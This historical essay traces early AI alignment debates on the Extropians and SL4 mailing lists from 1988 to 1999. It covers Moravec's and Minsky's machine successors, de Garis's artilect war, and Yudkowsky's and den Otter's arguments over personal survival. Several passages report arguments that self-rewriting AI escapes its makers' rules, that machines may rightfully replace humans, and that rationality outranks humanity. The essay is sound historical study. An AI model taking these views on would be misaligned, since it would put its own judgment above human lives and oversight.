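# How personal stakes and differing values shaped early AI alignment strategies

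## The mailing lists and the three questions that divided them

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence to act in ways that are good for people. It is hardest with machines more intelligent than the people who build them, a case few academics worked on in the 1990s. Most of the early argument about it took place on email lists, among programmers, philosophers, economists and hobbyists, and moved to blogs and forums after 2006. They disagreed about when such machines would arrive and how the machines would behave. The participants also wanted different things. Some hoped the machines would save them from dying, others put the survival of the human species first, and a few thought a machine's mind could be worth as much as a person's.

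### From the Extropians to LessWrong

The Extropians list opened in 1991. Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to escape the limits of human biology, and their politics were libertarian. Max More, a young English philosopher living in Los Angeles, ran the movement's Extropy Institute from his apartment. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a feature in the British newspaper *The Observer*, reported about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the list.

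The list was private at first, and readers paid a fee. *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (1998) describes the early discussions as mostly between people who already knew each other. The organisers dropped the fee in about mid-1995, and strangers joined. Traffic varied widely. May (1996), in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, recalled that for most of 1993 the Extropians posted more than the Cypherpunks, a busy list about encryption and privacy. The organisers tried ratings and quotas to reduce the noise, and May, until then a very active contributor, had left by early 1994. That June, Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, forwarded the list's own figures, which showed 24 messages from 21 people between 23 May and 3 June. Traffic was high again by August 2000. *Extropians*, the archive's index for that month, lists 1,633 messages, more than fifty a day.

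Several posters became well known. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), which introduces a searchable archive, repeats Wikipedia's list of notable members. The list includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the future WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, and the digital money pioneers Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai. Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, began posting as a teenager. Hanson took part from 1991 but did not consider himself an Extropian.

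Yudkowsky also started the lists that broke away. In April 1999, he announced in *LIST: Singularitarians* a restricted list for people working to bring about the Singularity, the point when smarter-than-human minds begin to drive events. By his account, people on the Extropians list kept complaining that it had too little talk about what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many bad posts. He planned to vet every applicant but would relax the standards for "any random millionaire" who showed an interest.

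In 2000 Yudkowsky launched SL4, a mailing list for discussing the Singularity and how to design AI that would be safe for humans. The name stands for "shock level four", the top level on a scale of how startling future technologies are. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* explains that level four concerns a single technology, superhuman intelligence. SL4 had moderators, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list. It still had close ties to its parent, the Extropian list. The Extropy Institute lent its server for that chat, SL4's first, and SL4's chat page from about 2004 mentions a dozen or more people in the room at any hour and considerable overlap with the Extropian and immortalist rooms on the same machine.

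Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote, followed in November 2006. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily, sometimes about AI but mostly about how people reason badly. LessWrong, a community forum that opened in 2009, grew out of those posts. *everything-list and the Singularity* (Wei Dai, 2010), a message to another mailing list, described LessWrong as sponsored by Bostrom's institute at Oxford and effectively "owned" by Yudkowsky. By spring 2011, LessWrong had roughly a thousand times SL4's traffic.

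Many of the same people moved from one venue to the next. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists Dai's threads on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and on LessWrong from 2009. So when the opinion in a 2012 forum comment differs from that in a 1999 email, it is often because the same person changed their mind. The difference can also reflect the audience, since a paid club, an open list, a moderated list and a public forum attract different readers.

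### The technologies, and why they were personal

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Vernor Vinge, a novelist and professor of computer science, gave the Singularity its name. He wrote that with the creation of intelligences greater than our own "human history will have reached a kind of singularity", a point where extrapolation fails. *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), written for the Extropians, distinguished this meaning from others that the word had acquired. Some people used it for the date when computers would match the raw processing power of a brain, which the best-known projection put at 2035. Others meant a curve that goes to infinity. If computers double in speed every two years while humans do the research, and AIs running on those computers then take over the research, the next doubling takes one year,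 the one after that six months, then three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, when the calculated speed becomes infinite. Yudkowsky admitted that he had entertained this idea half-seriously, but he kept to Vinge's sense of the word, in which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and people can no longer predict what follows.

The expected route there was a seed AI, a program built to improve its own design repeatedly until it became superintelligent. Each version would be better at programming than the last, so it could make improvements that the last could not. Members disagreed about how much warning people would get. When a newcomer asked in August 1999 what people meant by "surviving" the Singularity, Eugene Leitl, a regular, replied that the times might get too interesting "for monkeys to survive", with a period of great turmoil to get through first. Yudkowsky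 replied in *Re: Singularity?* that this was untrue. He wrote that "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic", given a planetary computer network, some seed AI code and a badly secured nanotechnology lab.

Two other technologies offered ways to create superhuman minds from human ones. Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer, where it could run faster or in several copies. Intelligence amplification means raising human intelligence through means such as drugs, genetic changes or implants. In *The Plan to Singularity*, written around 2000, Yudkowsky judged AI the easier project and set a target date of 2010, though he considered 2005 better.

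Cryonics was the only item that people could already buy. A company preserves the customer's body, or only the head, at very low temperature after death, in the hope that later technology can repair and revive it. According to McClellan, More was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor, and many members had come to the movement through cryonics. One of them, Regina Pancake, signed up after a car crash. Another, Romana Machado, included a cryonics contract in a list of five things to do against entropy, along with financial planning.

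A cryonics contract is a bet on the other technologies. Nobody could revive a frozen patient in 1995, or can now, so customers need a far more capable civilisation to arise and choose to revive them. The living also had a stake in how soon these technologies arrived. If the Singularity came in 2035, as projected, More, who was 30 in 1995, would be about 70, Hanson about 76 and Yudkowsky in his mid-fifties. If it came a few decades later, some of them would miss it. People also plotted when medicine might begin adding more than a year to life expectancy each year, since anyone alive at that point might never have to die of old age. The machines expected to bring about the Singularity might also kill everyone. In September 1998 a poster in the thread *Singularity mailing list* was already advertising a separate list, called transtopia, for practical ways to prepare for the Singularity and survive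 it.

Nobody surveyed the members on how much weight they gave to any of this, but More was open about a personal stake even when discussing pollution. He told McClellan that Extropians cared about the environment because they planned to be around for a long time: "It's not our children and grandchildren we're worried about. It's ourselves."

### Three questions and four strategies

In that remark, More answered the first of three questions that recurred on the lists for the next thirty years: what do I stand to gain or lose? A person who expects to die in twenty years without radical new technology has more reason to want it soon, and to accept some risk for it, than a person who has no hope of being saved by it.

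A second question was whether humanity's interests come first. A person can care about the human species well beyond their own lifetime, or care about intelligence and progress in general and see the species as the current carrier of both. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) wrote of values "centered on our well being", but it is unclear who "we" would be after uploading, or after some people had redesigned their own brains.

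The third question is whether an AI has worth of its own. If a machine can think, feel and want things, its life might count as much as a human life, and a future with machines and no people might be a good one. If it cannot, or if its worth never equals a person's, that future would be a catastrophe.

Hanson's *Do we differ more on values or facts?* (August 2000) gave the list a way to separate questions like these from questions of fact. It used the standard account of a decision, in which a person picks the action *a* that maximises the sum of P(*s* | *a*) × V(*s*) over all states of the world *s*. P represents the person's beliefs about how likely each state is, given each action, and V represents how much they would like each state compared with the others. All three questions above are mainly about V. Suppose two members agree that a crash programme to build AI has a 70 percent chance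 of ending in a thriving machine civilisation with no humans in it. If one supports the programme because they count machine minds as equals, and the other opposes it because they count them as nothing, more forecasting would not resolve their disagreement.

Hanson wanted to know whether list members and outsiders were divided more by values or by facts. In a follow-up five days later, Hanson (2000), in *Re: Do we differ more on values or facts?*, reported only one straight answer, John Clark's "Values I think." One member thought it was obviously both, Leitl thought it depended on the case, and T.0. Morrow doubted that the distinction would hold up. An unsigned reply in the same thread, *Re: Do we differ more on values or facts?* (2000), raised the difficulty that what looks like a clash of values is sometimes a disagreement about facts. This bears directly on AI, because whether a machine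 deserves moral concern depends partly on whether it has experiences, a factual question that nobody on the list knew how to settle.

The strategies that people drew from all this fall into four groups.

- Friendly AI: build a superintelligence whose own goals are reliably good for humans, before somebody builds one without such goals.
- Control: keep people or public institutions in authority over AI, whatever the machines' own goals turn out to be.
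- Human enhancement first: make people more intelligent, or upload them, before anyone builds a superhuman AI.
- Acceleration: develop AI as fast as possible.

"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's own term, and his *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is a book-length treatment of it. "Control camp" is a label applied in hindsight to people who made similar arguments but didn't form an organized group. The groups also overlapped. The charter of Yudkowsky's 1999 list called for the Singularity "as fast as possible", which is an acceleration position, but he changed his mind within a few years.

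A member's answer to any one of the three questions did not determine which strategy they supported. Someone who mainly wanted not to die could support acceleration, because it promised rescue sooner, or Friendly AI, because a carelessly built AI might kill them. Someone who put humanity first could end up in any of the first three groups, depending on whether they thought humans could specify good goals for a machine, hold authority over something cleverer than themselves, or make themselves cleverer in time. Factual beliefs strongly influenced these choices, so anyone who explains a person's strategy by their values has to show that their factual beliefs would not have been enough to explain it.

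### Reading the archives

Much of this argument survives in dated messages written before anyone knew how AI would develop. That makes the archives better evidence of what someone thought in 1999 than an interview given twenty years later. Published figures for their size differ depending on whether they include the list's successor, extropy-chat. The maker of the 2026 searchable archive first counted 130,000 messages by 2,000 authors over about eight years. Adrian Tymes then pointed out the successor, and including it brought the total to 256,000 messages over twenty years. Members regarded the successor as the same list on a new platform, and *POLL: Principles of Extropy* (2004) records that even the word "extropians" had by then gone out of use.

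Neither figure covers the beginning. In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom, a longtime member, explained that the early list had forbidden copying and that nobody had archived its first days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied largely in capitals, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria, and told Newstrom that he would have to shoot him. The public record starts in 1996, so most of the earlier discussions, in which a small group of friends first talked these ideas over, are lost. Some date stamps are also unreliable. The index for August 2000 has messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' clocks were wrong. Most of the messages have nothing to do with AI. That month's threads include tofu safety, gun laws, copyright and the sinking of the submarine *Kursk*.

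The people who wrote to the lists had chosen to join, and in the early years had paid to, so they don't represent any wider group. Many shared an interest in living forever before they discussed AI. Some used invented names. "QueeneMUSE" was among those who answered Hanson, and More was born Max O'Connor. Some wrote to provoke. In November 2000, Russell, in *Re: Extropians Mailing List --Approval Procedure*, told a reader who wanted to switch from the digest to individual emails that the administrators now required a phone number and home address because of abuses such as personal attacks. Jokes and exaggeration are common, as in the threat to shoot Newstrom, so a single violent or heartless sentence is weak evidence of a settled view. A position that someone holds over several messages and defends against objections is much stronger evidence. Motives are even harder to establish. A cryonics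 contract shows that its owner hoped to live longer, but not that this hope decided the owner's opinion about AI, unless the owner wrote that it did.

Private discussions are also missing from the public archives, which are therefore fuller on what people believed to be right than on what they planned to do about it. The charter of the 1999 Singularitarian list sent philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a future is desirable in principle back to the Extropians. The list kept practical plans, business ideas and anything too sensitive for public discussion. Members were to treat posts as semi-confidential unless marked otherwise, though Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularitarians policy*, considered giving outsiders a weekly summary, perhaps with the names and proprietary ideas removed. His announcement of the list carried a standing disclaimer under his signature: "Unless otherwise specified,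 I'm not telling you everything I think I know."

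## Machines as humanity's heirs, 1988 to 1998

In *Mind Children* (1988), published three years before the Extropians list opened, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that intelligent machines would be humanity's rightful successors. He predicted, and looked forward to, a "postbiological" world in which the human race had lost its place to "its own artificial progeny". Several of the list's members took up the idea in the 1990s, though many of them wanted to be there themselves, which Moravec's prediction did not promise.

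### Moravec's and Minsky's robot children

Moravec argued that for most of the history of life, a species could pass on what worked only through its genes. Then animals began to learn, and humans began to teach one another and to store what they knew in books and computers. Culture still depended on human bodies, but machines were doing more of the work each year. He predicted that once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture would pass from one generation of machines to the next. He called this a genetic takeover, in which human DNA "will find itself out of a job".

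A reader could accept every step of this story and still think the outcome a disaster. It is hopeful only if knowledge and culture are the part of humanity most worth keeping. Moravec came close to defending that judgement when he complained that death destroys most of what a person has worked to learn, even though their genes survive in their relatives.

Moravec also estimated when computers would match the human brain. *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, starts from the retina, which sends about a million signals down the optic nerve ten times a second. Computer vision programs needed at least 100 instructions per signal, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, about the power of the fastest commercial supercomputer of the day. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied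 the retina's figure by 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. The price of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. The multiplier is a guess, but a tenfold error in it would move the dates by only about seven years.

Moravec advised researchers to develop robot software in the order in which animals had evolved similar abilities. They should first build robots that could see and move, then let the robots learn from signals of success and trouble, and then add an internal simulator of the world in which a robot could try out actions safely. He expected general-purpose robots by about 2000, good simulators by 2020, and a merger with conventional reasoning programs from about 2030. He thought the same machinery would make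 robots kind. If the simulator included models of people's states of mind, and a program sent a trouble signal whenever one of those models was in distress, the robot would learn to avoid causing distress.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reached a similar view by considering the defects of human beings. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an article for *Scientific American*, Minsky (1994) observed that medicine had raised average life expectancy but not the maximum, which seemed stuck near 115 years. He also cited experiments suggesting that people retain no more than about two bits per second. Someone who learned at that rate for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would store about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky proposed replacing worn-out organs, then adding new parts to the brain, and eventually replacing the brain itself, using machines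 that could work at the scale of atoms. The resulting minds might think a million times faster than ours, so that half a minute would feel like a year.

For neuroscientists, this meant finding out what each of the brain's hundreds of specialised regions does, since anyone who understood a region could try to extend it. For AI researchers, it meant giving up the search for a single principle of intelligence. Minsky thought that people cope well with surprises because the brain represents a problem in several ways at once and switches to another when one fails, and he wanted programs to do the same. He also listed questions he thought no popular ethical system could answer, such as how many of these "mind-children" to make, what they should know, and who should decide.

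Minsky predicted that robots would inherit the earth, "but they will be our children." He dismissed philosophers who held that machines would always lack some vital spark. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, quotes him as writing in 1991 that some machines were "already potentially more conscious than are people". His hopeful view of robots as our children depends on the belief that machines can be conscious, because otherwise humanity's heirs would experience nothing.

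### Replacing people and becoming machines

Both men treated two different hopes as one. The first is that machines will replace people and do well, which a person alive now can enjoy only as a parent enjoys the thought of a child's future. The second is that people will become the machines. If someone died in 2010 and worthy machines arrived in 2040, the first hope would have come true, but that person's hope of becoming one of them would have failed.

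Moravec admitted that he wanted to become a machine. In *After Life* he wrote that some people, himself included, expected medicine to extend their lives and looked forward to "a few eons of exploring the universe". He thought it would be disappointing to be "grandly upstaged" by artificial offspring, because there was little point in living so long if the machines had to explain their discoveries in baby talk. Genetic engineering would not help enough, in his view, since a superhuman made of protein and neurons would be only "a second-rate kind of robot".

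His solution was to move the mind out of the brain. In his scenario, a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that simulates that layer. The patient presses a button to switch between the original tissue and the simulation. If they notice no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. By the end the skull is empty, the patient has never lost their train of thought, and the simulation wakes up in a new body. The gradual procedure is meant to persuade the reader that the patient is still the same person.

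Moravec added that the transferred mind could run a thousand times faster, copy itself and merge memories with other minds. Other people's skills would often be better than one's own, so the temptation to swap them in would be overwhelming. Eventually each mind would remember mostly other people's experiences, and identity would lose its present meaning. A person who became a machine to avoid being left out would therefore end up scattered through a civilisation of machines, which looks much like being slowly replaced.

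Minsky declined to separate the two. He wrote that by replacing every part of the body and brain we would be "making ourselves into machines", and he saw little sense in talking of "us" and "them". He too had noticed how strongly people differ on the personal side of the question. When he tried out his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, while his scientist friends told him they could use many centuries. The general resignation worried him, and he wondered whether people who felt they had so little to lose might be dangerous. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, also blurred the line between humans and their successors when he described humanity's role as "to become or create our successors".

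Max More was much clearer about which he wanted. His Extropian Principles, first published in 1990 and revised through the decade, included self-transformation from the start. He asked people to keep improving their character, mind and body, including by adding technology to the brain. This ideal only makes sense if the improved being is still the person who set out to improve, rather than a successor to someone who has died.

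More had worked on this problem in his doctoral dissertation in philosophy, *The Diachronic Self* (1995), which is about how someone can remain the same person through large changes. He argued that a person survives if enough of their memories, values and intentions continue from one stage to the next, whatever happens to the body. By that standard, a person could survive the surgery Moravec imagined. Moravec's merged minds are a harder case, because each swap of memories is small but very little of the original person remains at the end. Alexander Chislenko, another writer in the Extropians' circle, thought the difficulty lay in people's attitude. He conceded in 1998 that improvement beyond recognition looks much like destruction, and advised people to give up the idea of a fixed identity and think of themselves as a process.

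More wrote in 1998 that he looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, if he survived until then. Unlike someone who wanted only worthy successors, he needed this to become possible within his lifetime, and he needed any AI built earlier to leave him alone.

### De Garis's Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who spent the 1990s at a laboratory in Kyoto trying to build artificial brains, expected a war over whether machines should succeed humans. He called these future machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he divided people into "Cosmists", who would let the artilects evolve as they wished, and "Terras", whom he later called Terrans, who would stop them to keep humans dominant on Earth. He wrote that essay in May 1989, so the division is older than the Extropians list. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), an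 article for AI researchers, he called for a world conference on the "artilect debate". His book on the subject, *The Artilect War*, reached a second draft in 2001 and came out in 2005.

De Garis based his 1990 essay on the claim that an artilect would experiment on its own design and keep the changes that worked. It would have no higher goals by which to judge its most basic ones, so when it changed those, its only remaining standard might be survival. Humans could not follow what the changes meant, and the artilect might lose its sympathy for them. De Garis therefore thought it naive to expect obedience, and he considered Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, useless for a machine that rewrites itself. He also doubted that governments could enforce a ban without something like a world state, because each military would fear that its rival was building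 smarter robot soldiers.

De Garis gave the Cosmists a moral argument. If humanity had the power to begin the next phase of evolution, it might have a duty to do so, and refusing might be a "crime" on a cosmic scale. The Terras argued that human survival was at stake. De Garis considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their machines there, but pointed out that the machines might come back.

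Hal Finney brought the terms to the Extropians in August 1997, after reading an interview with de Garis in *Wired*. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) compared de Garis with Moravec, who also imagined the machines going into space but expected them to leave Earth in peace for some time. De Garis predicted that the Terrans would pursue the Cosmists to destroy them. Finney was not alarmed. He remarked that de Garis, who was then working on a brain of a million artificial neurons, had "a ways to go".

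In a 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, de Garis described a possible third camp, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, which was also More's hope. Some Cyborgs think they can prevent the war, since everyone could become an artilect, but de Garis expected the Terrans to see no difference between an advanced Cyborg and a machine and to attack both. He predicted billions of deaths, mainly by extending a graph of the death tolls of major wars since Napoleon, which is weak support for such a specific forecast.

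The votes de Garis held after his talks are more informative. He asked people whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk that they might decide" to wipe humanity out. Audiences usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. Both the machines' godlike abilities and the danger are premises of the question, so it comes closer than most to separating the values in Hanson's formula from the probabilities. The separation is incomplete because the question doesn't specify the size of the risk, and people who voted differently may have had different levels of risk in mind. The audiences had also just listened to de Garis, who counted himself among the undecided while directing a project in China to build an artificial brain.

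### The Singularity as the meaning of life

Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians in November 1996. Yudkowsky (1996) wrote in *Sites* that the essay explained why humans could not comprehend beings smarter than themselves and why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. It also supplied an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

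A thread titled "Singularity-worship" followed in December, and Yudkowsky answered the charge by setting out his reasoning. He argued that people justify most of their goals by pointing to other goals. For example, someone crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. If we keep asking why, we end up at desires that evolution or our upbringing gave us, and nothing justifies those. The meaning of life, if it exists, would be a goal that justifies itself and holds for every mind. Yudkowsky didn't know what it was, but he reasoned that a much greater intelligence could find out, so the sensible goal for now was to create one.

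Yudkowsky called such minds Powers, after Vinge's fiction, and predicted that a Power would automatically question all its goals and so look for the same ultimate goal. If that goal could override whatever its builders had put in, he thought, the Power would be ethical. He therefore warned against building in anything like Asimov's laws, which might backfire. He believed that if human lives had objective meaning, the Powers would know it, and wrote that if they had none, then ethically speaking he did not care "if we get ground up for spare atoms".

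Yudkowsky and de Garis agreed that a mind able to rewrite itself would escape its makers' rules. De Garis concluded that nobody could predict its attitude to humans, while Yudkowsky concluded that it would be good. They differed because Yudkowsky believed that there was a moral truth to find and that a mind that found it would act on it. He qualified the second belief with an "if", but ended the message by stating flatly that the Powers "won't knock us off".

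Damien Sullivan, a Caltech student who posted as Twirlip of Greymist, attacked this gap in *Re: Singularity-worship* (Sullivan, 1996). He asked how Yudkowsky could know that a Power which found the meaning of life would be ethical when Yudkowsky did not know what the meaning was. Sullivan himself expected no answer to the question of life's meaning: "The universe exists. Life lives and breeds." He replied "I care" to the line about spare atoms. No forecast could have settled their disagreement, because Yudkowsky made the value of human lives depend on an objective meaning, while Sullivan valued them without one.

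Sullivan also denied that superhuman minds would be beyond human understanding. In computing theory, a universal machine can simulate any other computer, given enough time and memory. Sullivan held that people have this ability and dogs do not, so a human could in principle work through a Power's thoughts, even ones that no human could have invented in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky had already granted that such a simulation was possible, but argued that it would take billions of years of labour, which made the point irrelevant in practice.

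Another critic, who had written to Yudkowsky privately, thought the term "self-justifying" was meaningless because justification is a relationship between two different things. Yudkowsky replied on the list that reference is also a relationship, yet some sentences refer to themselves. His reply shows that the term can have a meaning, but not that any goal is self-justifying. The critic's broader complaint was that Yudkowsky treated important open questions as settled.

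The thread's title stayed in use long afterward. The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci finds close parallels between popular robotics books, which promise immortality through uploading, and Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Such parallels may help explain an idea's appeal, but Sullivan's question about the ethics of the Powers was the more damaging criticism. By 2004 Yudkowsky was calling his earlier belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake.

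### Could humans understand their successors?

If nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody can steer towards a good version of it, and speed is almost the only thing left to argue about. In 1998 Hanson organised a debate on the Singularity concept in Vinge (1993), *Technological Singularity*. According to the debate's web page, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join in on the Extropians list.

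Hanson thought Vinge was wrong to compare humans trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. Goldfish can't think abstractly, he argued, whereas people have general language and a growing science of minds, and groups of people already understand things that no single member does. A poster in the thread *Re: The Singularity* (1998) had argued much the same in July, saying that a superintelligence might be "bigger and faster, but understandable". The poster added that people's understanding could be out of date by the time they reached it, as when an old computer takes more than a day to crack a code that changes daily.

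In his replies, Vinge claimed more modestly that superhuman intelligence would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson found it hard to object to that and moved on to the timing, which he now considered the central issue. Max More also doubted the timing. He expected superintelligences to need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower organisations, so change would speed up without a sudden break.

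Other members asked who the posthumans would be. Finney recalled meeting the idea in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, in which people wake from suspended animation to find the Earth empty. He thought the novel's clues pointed to a group mind, formed by technology resembling telepathy, rather than to advanced AI. Michael Lorrey compared the Singularity to a horizon, in a message that den Otter (1998) quoted and answered in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*. As people amplified their own intelligence, they would see further, so the horizon would keep receding and they would never reach it. This picture suits More's ideal, since only people who stayed as they were would lose sight of what was coming, but it isn't reassuring if an AI surpasses humans first.

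Bostrom objected that defining the Singularity as unpredictable discouraged thought about how to make it go well. He expected a superintelligence to keep the values its creators gave it, barring a serious mistake, and called it an error to assume that any sufficiently intelligent being would abandon them for a worthier purpose. In his view, it could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches if someone built it to do so. If Bostrom was right, Yudkowsky's 1996 argument failed and the choice of which values to build in was crucial.

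Yudkowsky's confidence had slipped by then. On 7 September, the second day of the open debate, he told the list in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) that his earlier certainty had been "suspiciously malleable" to his own desires. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms, since simple efficiency might require it. He said he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, those he loved and the whole human race, and asked whether it was so terrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater".

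The chance of that outcome made little difference to his plans. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity would stay about the same if the probabilities were anywhere between 0 and 90 percent. His plans at this point therefore rested mostly on his values and on one factual belief, that some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction. "Why push it off, even if we could?" he asked. In 1999 other list members, who put their own survival first, answered him.

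## The 1999 argument over personal survival

The member who pressed Yudkowsky hardest used the name "den Otter". He wanted to become a superintelligence himself, and wanted other people to hold AI back until he could. Yudkowsky wanted AI as soon as anyone could build it, and wrote that neither his own survival nor humanity's was his goal. They argued in March 1999 and again from late July to early August. Both men put dates and probabilities on their views, so a reader can work out how much of the disagreement was over what they expected to happen and how much was over what they wanted.

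### March: whom to trust with the first upload

The March thread opened with a philosophical objection to Yudkowsky's reasoning about a seed AI that starts without a fixed purpose, a design he had published in *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He reasoned that either some goals have value or none do. If none do, no choice is worse than any other, so a mind loses nothing by acting as if some do. Let *p* be the probability that some goals have objective value, and *D* the objective advantage of creating a superintelligence over not creating one. The expected advantage is *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × 0, and its sign depends only on *D*, however small *p* is. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that a goal can have value to the person who holds it and to nobody else. The zero in the formula then becomes *S*, the amount by which that person prefers creating a superintelligence to not creating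 one. For someone who expects the machine to kill them, *S* is large and negative.

Yudkowsky still had no idea what objective morality required, but he also had a practical argument that did not depend on ethics. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology, machines that build things and take them apart atom by atom, before 2015 and possibly as early as 2003. He thought the most realistic date for a seed AI was 2020 and the most optimistic was 2006. He estimated that a human could become the first superintelligence in about 2040, or 2025 at the earliest. He gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of surviving all this, and said he could not be picky about the kind of Singularity he got.

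Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quoted those estimates on 25 March and replied that people had to be picky. He would rather have no Singularity than one that left him at the mercy of posthuman gods. He did not care whether such a god had started as a program or a person, since he thought nobody could predict either. If objective morality required him to die, he wrote, "it can go and kiss my ass". He argued that a rational person would delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself". When trouble started, he thought, people should leave for somewhere like Mars and continue uploading research there.

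Yudkowsky answered a few hours later on den Otter's own terms. He argued that if superintelligences that began as AIs turned out hostile, those that began as humans almost certainly would too. Only the first person to transcend would then survive, so den Otter's chance started at one in six billion and could not exceed one in a hundred, since everyone else would have the same incentive to sabotage their rivals. Yudkowsky concluded that building an AI as fast as possible gave anyone, including selfish people, a better chance "of getting whatever you want". Billy Brown, another regular, attacked the Mars plan in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999). He pointed out that an industrial civilisation needs hundreds of thousands of specialists, and that one that keeps advancing probably needs several million people.

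Michael Lorrey thought the delay was unworkable for a simpler reason. If nobody would let anyone else go first, nobody would ever upload. He saw the problem as one of trust and proposed screening the first candidates with lie detectors and voice analysis, then having them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter, who trusted no one, expected screening to catch only bad liars. He also expected the rich to bribe the investigators or refuse to take part, and even a kind candidate to change unpredictably after uploading. He preferred that a small group, bound by contract, pool its money and transcend at the same moment.

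Yudkowsky wrote that he would not trust a human either, only a mind whose source code he could read, and that he would choose Elisson, the AI in his design, over himself. He added that any organisation able to upload someone would pass over den Otter for a decent altruist such as Lee Daniel Crocker, another member. Crocker declined the compliment in a message that Lorrey quoted. He said that he was an altruist because he needed other people's cooperation, and that if, as a superintelligence, he found a better use for some people's atoms, he was "more committed to rationality than to humanity".

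Lorrey proposed giving the first uploads built-in restrictions, like Asimov's Laws, until about 10,000 people had uploaded and could keep one another in check. Yudkowsky doubted that a superintelligence would keep a promise. He argued that people evolved personal integrity because they make mistakes, have different goals and can hurt one another, and that a being far above everyone else would no longer be in that position.

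Brown thought all of them were worrying too much about the first upload. The brain is a large, messy set of neural networks with no clean source code, so he expected a lone uploaded person to struggle to improve it. By the time that person made one crude modification, many others would have uploaded. If he was right, den Otter's race and Lorrey's oath mattered little.

Brown also reached Yudkowsky's conclusion, though his forecasts were nearly the opposite. He thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving advanced technology without any early success in AI, and he saw little danger in superintelligence. He still wanted faster progress, because the longer practical immortality took, the more people would die before it arrived. Nick Bostrom replied that if a superintelligence would be even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, we could all be dead unless its makers had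 taken care to make it ethical.

Brown answered that a superintelligence would work out its own ethics, which would more likely be correct than ours, and that moving atoms would be too slow to interest it. He imagined a mind running 10¹² times faster than a human one. To such a mind, one day of construction work would feel like nearly three billion years, so he expected it to leave for somewhere more exotic, such as the surface of a neutron star. This is a weak reason for confidence, because the mind could leave slower machines behind to build for it.

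Lorrey also ended up hopeful, but for a different reason. He expected a market for AI companions that cost less to raise than children. He thought most of these AIs would grow up fond of their human "parents" and would help develop uploading so that the parents could join them.

### July: four dates and a joint upload

Den Otter raised the subject again on 22 July. He called building a seed AI and hoping for its benevolence "reckless to the point of being suicidal", and proposed developing uploading instead, then uploading everyone in the project at once. He was surprised that so many fierce individualists were eager to throw themselves on the mercy of a machine. paul@i2.to (1999) agreed in *IA vs. AI was*, which gave the thread its name (IA stands for intelligence amplification). The poster felt outnumbered and wrote that no other issue had done more to alienate him from the Extropian movement.

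Yudkowsky replied that nanotechnology would become possible in 2015, AI beyond the human level in 2020, uploading in 2040 and uploading for the average person in 2060. For everyone to upload at the same time, he argued, den Otter would have to prevent a nanotechnology war for 45 years and AI for 40, and then stop dictators and everyone on the list from uploading for 20. Yudkowsky also asked to be counted among the AI researchers whom paul@i2.to distrusted, because he had openly declared that "my first allegiance is not to humanity".

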